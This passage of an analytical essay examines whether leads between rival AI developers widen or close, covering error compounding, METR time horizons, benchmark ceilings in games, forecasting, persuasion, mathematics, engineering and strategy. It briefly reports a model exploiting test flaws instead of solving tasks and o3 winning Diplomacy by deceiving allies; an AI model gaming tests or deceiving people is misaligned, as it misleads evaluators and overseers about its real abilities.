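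The same problem arises with accuracy. Engineers often measure accuracy in "nines", so a system that is right 99.9% of the time has three. If, as Fogelson and colleagues approximate, a system's error rate is proportional to the part of its loss that can still shrink, each extra nine takes about 2.8 million times (10^(1/0.155)) the compute. At the growth rates above, the leader would gain a nine every 5.6 years and the follower one every 10.9 years. The gap between them would therefore widen in nines while narrowing in percentage points.

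More nines are worth having when the amount or importance of the work grows. If an airline makes a million automatic landings a year, going from six nines to seven cuts expected failures from one a year to one in ten years, and the next nine prevents far fewer. A company whose AI agents take ten times as many actions every few years needs another nine each time to keep the number of failures constant. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that if more capable AI can do more damage each time it acts against its users' wishes, the expected harm can rise even as such behaviour becomes rarer.

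### How errors per step add up

The third pair of scores is success on a task of fixed length and the longest task that a system can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, connect them with a simple model. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never repairs a mistake, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can finish with probability s is therefore

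n = ln s / ln p

Suppose that the leader makes an error on 0.1% of steps and the follower on 1%. Later, both cut their error rates tenfold.

| Steps in the task | Leader, 0.1% errors | Follower, 1% errors | Leader, 0.01% errors | Follower, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | practically 0 | 36.8% | under 0.01% |

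At the start, the leader and the follower are fairly close on a 10-step task, but only the leader has any real chance of finishing a 1,000-step task. After the improvement, they are almost level at 10 steps. The follower can now finish 1,000 steps about a third of the time, but only the leader has any real chance of finishing 10,000.

The gap in success has the same form as the gap in loss, with steps instead of years, so it also has a peak. Before the improvement, the gap is widest at about 255 steps, where the leader succeeds 77% of the time and the follower 8%. Afterwards it is widest at about 2,560 steps, with the same two success rates. The largest gap is therefore the same size but occurs on tasks ten times as long. Further improvement will move it to still longer tasks without shrinking it, as long as the leader's error rate remains a tenth of the follower's.

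A leader therefore keeps its advantage only if there are valuable tasks long enough for its lower error rate to matter. If no useful job in a domain takes more than 100 steps, the follower has nearly caught up. In research, though, a project that takes a thousand steps may well lead to one that takes ten thousand. It also matters whether the work can be split into short pieces and each piece checked. If a checker catches nine out of ten of the follower's mistakes and gets them fixed, the follower's effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same as the leader's without a checker. The leader can use a checker too, but where checking is easy, short tasks may be all anyone needs.

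Sinha and colleagues say they assumed constant error rates and no repairs for simplicity, and their own experiment shows that error rates change. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first step, but even the best of this group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted false totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less affected. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not have this problem. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps, and the next best 432. With constant error rates, those figures would mean errors on 0.03% and 0.16% of steps, a difference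 that would be hard to measure by testing single steps.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known unbounded measure in AI is what METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, calls the *time horizon*. It measures the length of a task by how long skilled humans take to do it, instead of by the number of steps. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

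METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or computer security to do each task, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve for each system,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and a and b are numbers that the fit finds. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b). A horizon of two hours does not mean that the system works for two hours, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer, with little knowledge of the project, could do in two hours.

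The results fit the model of independent steps only roughly. In that model, a system with a two-hour horizon would have about an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's curve were right and the attempts were independent. The step model also implies that a system's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but in METR's data the ratio is about five. Many failures seem to come from a skill the system lacks entirely rather than from a chance slip. A follower in that position would have to gain the missing skill, because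 making fewer slips would not be enough.

Fogelson and colleagues use METR's numbers to compare the two scores for a pair of imaginary developers. Both start in March 2023 at the level of GPT-4. The leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, as in METR's trend, and the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed because its compute grows more slowly. With the paper's published constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks is largest in late 2026, when the leader succeeds about 84% of the time and the follower 50%. By early 2033 that gap is less than three percentage points, but the leader's horizon is about 14,000 hours, or seven years of work, and the follower's is 67 hours. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts.

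### Measuring an unbounded score with a limited test

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can estimate one only if its test includes tasks long enough that the system fails some of them. In the January version of the test, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

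Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the system often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated those attempts. A comparison between two rivals is unreliable if one scoring choice can change the result by a factor of 24.

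METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are for tasks whose answers a program can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

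Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon on that work is therefore probably a few hours at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Each rival's horizon on its real work would be the better measure for a contest between them, but rivals have little reason to publish it in a comparable form.

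Even a precise horizon would not show how much better the leader is. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A leader at 30 minutes might be barely ahead of a follower at 3. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may also be ranges of longer tasks over which difficulty barely increases.

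Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and holds that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A higher score can show that one system is better than another, but not by how much. If he is right, nobody can say whether a capability gap is closing until they name what the capability is for and measure that, for example in money earned or aircraft shot down.

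### What the theorems assume

The MIT results depend on the follower sharing in the field's progress. If a leader keeps its best algorithms secret, the follower's compute grows more slowly. Suppose the follower's algorithms improve by a factor of 1.67 a year instead of 2.8, so that it needs two years to gain what the leader gains in one. The loss gap then peaks at 0.34 after 4.1 years, instead of 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the gap is still 0.21, more than twice as large as with full sharing. It eventually closes as long as the follower gains something from chips or algorithms, and never closes otherwise. Even on a meek measure, how long a lead lasts thus depends largely on how knowledge spreads, for example through published papers, staff who change jobs, and distillation.

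The theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, but the leader's spending cannot grow exponentially for that long. A developer whose largest training run costs $1 billion, and who multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, would be spending about $100 trillion after nine years, roughly the world's annual economic output. Once the leader's spending grows only as fast as the follower's, the ratio between their compute stays fixed. The gap in loss then keeps closing, while the gap on a score that follows ln C stops growing. The leader's time horizon would stay a fixed multiple of the follower's, so the difference in hours would still increase.

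Even a meek measure can favour the leader in the short run. The gap starts and ends at zero, so it has to grow before it shrinks, and it takes three or four years to peak. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", because only a few organisations have the most powerful systems and governments can regulate them more easily. They add that it also lets small groups accumulate power. A window of this kind is enough for Bostrom's argument, provided that the leader acts before it closes.

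Fogelson and colleagues expect export controls on chips to keep the gap open on a mighty measure, but only to delay the rival on a meek one, as long as the rival's chips and algorithms keep improving. Some dangerous abilities are probably of the meek kind, because most of the harm becomes possible once a system passes a threshold. An AI that can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon is about as dangerous as one that explains the process better, and many developers with small budgets may eventually have such an AI. But the harm an attacker can do also depends on how good the defenders' systems are.

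### Contests where only rank counts

Some prizes go to whoever is best, however small the difference. A government may give a contract to the highest-scoring company, and a patent normally goes to one inventor even if a rival finishes the same invention a week later. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their classification does not cover such prizes, because the result depends on several competitors' abilities. Even as two systems approach the same maximum, the leader can win every time by staying slightly closer to it.

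Chance weakens this effect. Suppose two companies compete for a government contract by answering 1,000 test questions, and the leader is right 99.9% of the time and the follower 99.0%. The leader makes fewer mistakes in about 99.8% of such contests. If both companies cut their error rates tenfold, the leader wins outright only 60% of the time, and 37% of the contests end in a tie. If the government then raises the number of questions to 10,000, the leader is again nearly certain to win. The organiser of a contest can therefore decide whether a small lead matters. In a market or a war, often nobody can do this, and each competitor will look for the conditions in which its small advantage matters most.

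A lead in time can be enough to win every prize that goes to whoever is first. If one state's AI always finds the same software flaws as its rival's, but a week later, that state is never first, even if the two lists of flaws eventually match.

Nuclear deterrence does not depend on rank, because a state with fewer and older missiles than its enemy can still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive the attack.

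## How close AI is to the ceiling, domain by domain

On a bounded measure, a follower whose compute keeps growing eventually catches up with the leader. This could take a year or a century, depending on how far the best systems still are from the ceiling. Researchers can measure that distance exactly only in a few small games. Elsewhere they have to infer it from comparisons with people, the returns to extra effort, or problems that nobody has solved.

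### Games

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and their computers had worked on the proof on and off since 1989. A program that contains the solution will never lose, even to a future program.

To see how strength approaches such a ceiling, Andy Jones trained about 200 programs to play Hex (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021). In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board of any size, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used the method of AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine cells. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, so every other rating gave the distance to the ceiling.

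With very little compute, the programs played at random. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Ratings stopped rising at zero Elo, where the best programs won about half their games against MoHex.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. Doubling the compute gave an expected score of 59%, which is lower than in Hex, and they do not know why. In both games, the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until play was almost perfect, then levelled off. In a domain without a perfect player for comparison, a long record of steady gains is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

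A ceiling can also be out of reach even when the rules are simple. In Jones's experiments, adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. His fastest nine-by-nine program took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, the same card would need about 300 days for a thirteen-by-thirteen board and almost 100,000 years for a nineteen-by-nineteen board, the size used in go.

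Nobody can test a chess engine (a chess-playing program) against a perfect opponent from the start of the game, because computers have tables of perfect play only for positions with seven or fewer pieces. The chess website Rebel 13 reported in October 2021 that the draw rate between top engines was often 80 to 90%. To find out whether the engines could still improve, the site matched them against copies of themselves that had less time to think. Against a copy with one second a move, Stockfish 14 scored 55.4% with two seconds and 66.8% with sixteen. Komodo Dragon 2.5 scored 74.4% with sixteen. More time would not help a perfect player, so neither engine was perfect at one second a move.

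Stockfish gained 38 rating points from the first doubling of its time but only 24 from the fourth, while Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about a thousand points lower, still gained 112 from the fourth. Frequent draws also made the stronger side's advantage look smaller. When Stockfish with sixteen seconds played Stockfish with eight, 89.2% of the games were draws and the copy with more time scored 53.4%. It won 8.8% of the games and lost 2.0%, or about four wins for every loss.

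If engines keep improving, even this advantage will fade. Intermittent Conjecture's blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical match with 12 wins for one side, none for the other and 123,765 draws. The two players' ratings would be almost identical, although one might be perfect and the other not. How far chess is from this point is uncertain. Around 2010, one reader of Friedel calculated from the rise in draws that perfect play would rate about 3800, 200 points below Friedel's own estimate. Rebel 13's test used fast games and engines that are now five years old, so today's best engines are probably closer to perfect play than its results suggest.

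Good results against ordinary opponents can also hide large weaknesses. In 2023, a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to find flaws in KataGo, a go program much stronger than any person. The new program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs could easily beat the new program. The leader in a closed game can therefore be close to the ceiling against most opponents and still lose to a weaker one that has learned its flaws.

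### Forecasting

Irreducible error puts a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, but nobody knows where that ceiling is for questions about politics or the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that trained people are already close to it. If they are right, AI systems should catch up with the best human forecasters and then stop improving.

AI has more or less caught up with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, a continuing test. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. The models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and the Institute extrapolated that they would draw level in November 2026. By July 2026, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several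 systems already had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

The Institute warns that this result relies on a statistical estimate of how superforecasters would have done on recent questions. It last collected their predictions in 2024, so the estimate becomes less reliable with time. It also says ForecastBench is not saturated, because AI systems may go on to beat the best people.

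Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than this price by August, and that none had beaten it by more than luck would explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The price may already reflect nearly everything that can be predicted from public information, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor. But a system that copied the price would also score well, so matching it is weak evidence of skill.

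*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes a similar objection. Its example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and markets swung towards the view that American interest rates would stop rising. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI that follows the market would have moved with it. This is one example, and Good Judgment competes with AI forecasters.

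Direct contests avoid some of these problems. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*), though the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus also runs contests between a team of its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI entrants. The AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means level, was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer 2026 gap is far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI.

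So far, AI has reached the human level without clearly passing it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people were near the limit. The results would look the same if AI were still improving fast and happened to be passing the human level now. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but within a year he had changed his mind (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The next year should help to decide between the two explanations. If models keep gaining 0.015 Brier points a year on ForecastBench, they will soon be as far ahead of superforecasters as they were behind in 2025. If they stay level for several seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim will look much stronger.

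Being first has brought little advantage so far. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the Metaculus Cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best AI entrants in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). One developer did turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but that is nearly sixteen doublings, and on a large enough market a few customers will do as well through luck.

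The contests also leave out much of what a government would want from a forecaster. Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within about four months, but a strategist may need to look years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI has also been weaker at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than superforecasters at these questions, and they are building a test to check.

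### Persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of irreducible error. Opinions measured on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot rise above 100, but there is no theory of how far a conversation of a given length could move them. The main evidence is therefore the comparison with skilled people, whom AI clearly outperforms.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, exchanged written messages with a person or an AI that tried to raise the rating, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of an AI chat about a neutral subject.

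| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
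| AI | An instruction to argue with facts | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best persuaders could win a £1,000 prize. The coaching tool showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21p per person, compared with 7p for the fundraisers.

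Most of the advantage came from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, so it was no better at choosing what to say. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the AI and the debaters may both be far from the ceiling.

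The researchers found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, even when many of the claims were false. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted one about 12, a difference of 1.6 doublings, and their effects differed by 4.2 points. If that rate held, the next doubling, to 74 claims, would add about 2.6 points. But the AI was already sending each participant about 1,900 words, which take around eight minutes to read at ordinary speed, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. That leaves little time to read more, so this method may be close to its ceiling. An AI could still become more persuasive by finding better arguments or by winning people's trust over months.

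Larger models seem to be only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and estimated that ten times the training compute adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect and a hundred times adds 3.2. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older and much larger GPT-4o. A follower with far less compute could therefore match a leader whose only advantage was scale.

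The effects also faded. When the 2026 researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The researchers also made a new request for donations and found no lasting effect from either. The experiments did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. They also did not set one AI against another, as rivals with equally good systems would. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer that supplies both sides could still gain influence, because it decides which positions its models will argue for.

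### Mathematics

Mathematics as a whole has no known ceiling, although any particular test of it does.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a test by the research institute Epoch AI that uses problems with known answers. That month, the institute also published a test made up of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its 68 problems, all of which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of such problems, chose them from 652 that were still open, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

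Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra had almost reached the maximum score on another mathematics test, which makes this the clearest example of a saturated benchmark in a domain with plenty of headroom.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems and its rivals solved none, a gap that probably reflects a real difference in ability. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so a model with the same ability would very probably have solved them too. The gap would be weaker evidence if every problem were equally hard for a model, since one with an independent 3% chance on each would solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time.

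Spending more on extra attempts still helped. Astra solved three more of the 68 problems, and each successful attempt cost between $363 and $1,384. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, while the original run cost about $20,000. Most of the remaining problems had two to five failed attempts each.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release that month of over 700 proofs. This count can't be compared directly with the score of two under fixed conditions, because it includes solutions found by anyone, with or without AI, using different methods and budgets. But it does show that some of the problems unsolved in August were not far beyond reach.

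*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) says that its scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability because it requires proofs in Lean. A system could find a correct argument and still fail because it can't write the argument in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result missing from the Lean library.

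They also describe First Proof, a test that uses ordinary written proofs. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published, and thirty experts judged the answers of four AI systems. Answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best single system scored six. The mathematicians had solved all ten, though each had chosen their own problem to work on.

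A perfect score on unsolved problems might not be possible. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in its other open set, where the answer must be an object that a computer can check, have no solution of the required form. A false Erdős conjecture doesn't cause this difficulty, since a system can disprove it, but some conjectures might be impossible either to prove or to disprove from Lean's basic assumptions. We therefore can't tell from a low score how much of the gap better mathematics could close. A solution also isn't necessarily very original, since famous problems are sometimes solved by a small change to a known method.

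### Engineering

Some parts of engineering have proven limits, and in a few of them people had almost reached the limit before modern AI existed. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a channel with random background noise can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second without errors. B is the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With a million hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the limit is four million bits per second.

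To approach Shannon's limit, engineers add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that needed, in theory, only 0.0045 decibels (about 0.1%) more power than Shannon's minimum. In their simulations, with blocks of ten million bits, it needed about 1% more. A superintelligent engineer could hardly improve on this. Codes for short messages have more room for improvement, because Shannon's limit assumes that messages can be as long as the engineer likes.

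Mobile networks became much faster after error-correcting codes were nearly perfect, because engineers used more frequencies, more antennas, and masts closer to the user. A leader in coding theory had little left to gain, but companies could still compete on other parts of the system.

Algorithms can also have proven limits. A program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings, and a million items have roughly 2 to the power of 18.5 million. Merge sort, an old method, never needs more than about 18.95 million comparisons, only 2.5% above the limit. But the proof covers only programs that work by comparison. If the items are whole numbers, a program can avoid the limit by sorting them by their digits.

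Other problems are still open. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes at least about n² steps, because a computer has to read every number. The best known method takes about n^2.37, and nobody knows whether a much better one exists. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for algorithms, multiplied two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method, from 1969, needs 49, so this was a small gain after more than fifty years. Batteries have a known limit that is still far away. A good lithium-ion cell stores around 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and the reaction of lithium with oxygen could in theory store about 3,500. Nobody has built a durable battery close to that figure, and poor design may not be the only reason.

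An aircraft or a data centre combines thousands of such parts, and improving it also means deciding what to build. No theorem limits these improvements, so engineering as a whole probably has a lot of room left. It is hard to measure how much of that room AI has used, because the usual tests cover only short programming tasks.

Several of those tests have stopped being useful. In 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, which contains 164 short programming exercises. The best model at the time solved 29% of them on its first attempt, and within about three years leading models solved more than 90%. In 2023 researchers tested the programs with about 80 times as many checks and found that some accepted programs were wrong, so the models were further from perfect than their scores suggested. SWE-bench Verified, in which systems repair real faults in published software, had the opposite problem. OpenAI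 audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, so part of the gap to 100% came from the test itself. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

A coding score can thus be near its maximum because the checks are easy, or stuck below it because the checks are faulty. Such a score doesn't show how well a system could design a new operating system, where the choice of design matters at least as much as correct code. Longer tasks, such as those METR uses for its time horizons, are better evidence of how much room is left for improvement, but they too favour work that a program can mark.

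### Strategy

Strategy matters greatly to claims about decisive advantage, and researchers know least about its ceiling. The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than chess is, because chess players see the whole board and cannot make or break agreements. In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so each has to decide whom to trust.

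In 2022 Meta entered its AI system Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, which placed it in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. This doesn't show how much better a player could be, because nobody knows what perfect play in Diplomacy looks like, and the best move depends on what the other players believe.

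Later tests have mostly set language models against one another. When the media company Every ran games of Diplomacy between models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its allies. Games between AIs can be used to rank the models, but they don't show how the models compare with the best people or how close they are to a ceiling. A strategy that works against trusting language models might fail immediately against experienced diplomats.

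War games add another difficulty because there are few of them. Early in 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other, and reported that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The results are useful evidence of how the models behave under pressure, but little evidence of skill. If two equally good players played all 21 games, one of them would win 14 or more about 19% of the time by luck. Winning the simulation also doesn't mean that the same decisions would have worked well for a real state.

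Business simulations measure performance in money, which has no upper limit. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The company estimated in late 2025 that a good but not necessarily optimal strategy could earn about $63,000, more than ten times the roughly $5,500 that the best model then finished with. Models have since done better. But the designers decided how the customers and suppliers behave, so a model that learns those habits may learn nothing that helps in a real market.

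The forecasting results are indirect evidence about strategy, which depends partly on prediction. If irreducible error keeps AI at about the level of the best human forecasters, AI has little room to improve at that part of strategy. The rest is finding options that nobody else has considered and hiding one's own plans, and none of these tests measures the best that anyone could do at either. Testing this would take long contests between teams of experienced people using different AI systems, with each side free to change its methods after a defeat. If better systems kept winning by as much as before, there would still be room to improve at strategy in that setting.

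### The six domains compared

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Domain | Is the ceiling known? | How near are the best AI systems? | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Exactly, for solved games such as checkers; for chess, it exists but nobody has located it | At the ceiling in solved games; probably close in chess | How often the best chess engines would lose to a perfect player |
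| Forecasting | It exists in principle, but nobody has measured it for politics or the economy | About level with the best people | Whether the best people were near the ceiling, and how AI does over several years |
| Persuasion | No | Well ahead of skilled people in written conversation | How much further opinions could move, and what happens when AI argues against AI |
| Mathematics | No | Near full marks on problems with known answers; 2 of 68 on open ones in the fixed-budget run | How many of the open problems anyone could solve |
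| Engineering | Proven for some parts, such as error-correcting codes; unknown for the whole | People had nearly reached some proven limits before modern AI; most design work remains open | How much better whole products could become |
| Strategy | No | Better than most people in one league of Diplomacy | Almost everything about the ceiling, since no test includes the best possible play |

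## Where rival AI developers differ most in 2026

Rival systems should perform more similarly as they near a ceiling and continue to differ where they can still improve. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, gives American and Chinese models the same tests in several domains, which is one way to check this. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, natural science, abstract reasoning, software engineering and computer security.

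### V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To get one figure from many tests, it used a method that psychologists developed for exams, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

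CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, weighting each domain equally, and converted them to an Elo-like scale in which tasks are the opponents. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, scored 1260. V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The average hides large differences between tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
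|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in published software | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
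| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult computer security challenges | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

The last column divides GPT-5.5's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by V4 Pro's. On SMT, the odds are 99/1, or 99, for GPT-5.5 and 96/4, or 24, for V4 Pro, a ratio of 4.1. On the security test, they are 71/29 and 32/68, a ratio of 5.2. By this measure, a three-percentage-point gap near the top of the scale is almost as large as a 39-point gap in the middle.

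In CAISI's formula, the odds that a model succeeds on a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When we divide the leader's odds by the follower's on the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. If a single ability determined performance on every task, the ratio would be the same for all of them, easy or hard.

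### How far to trust the ratios

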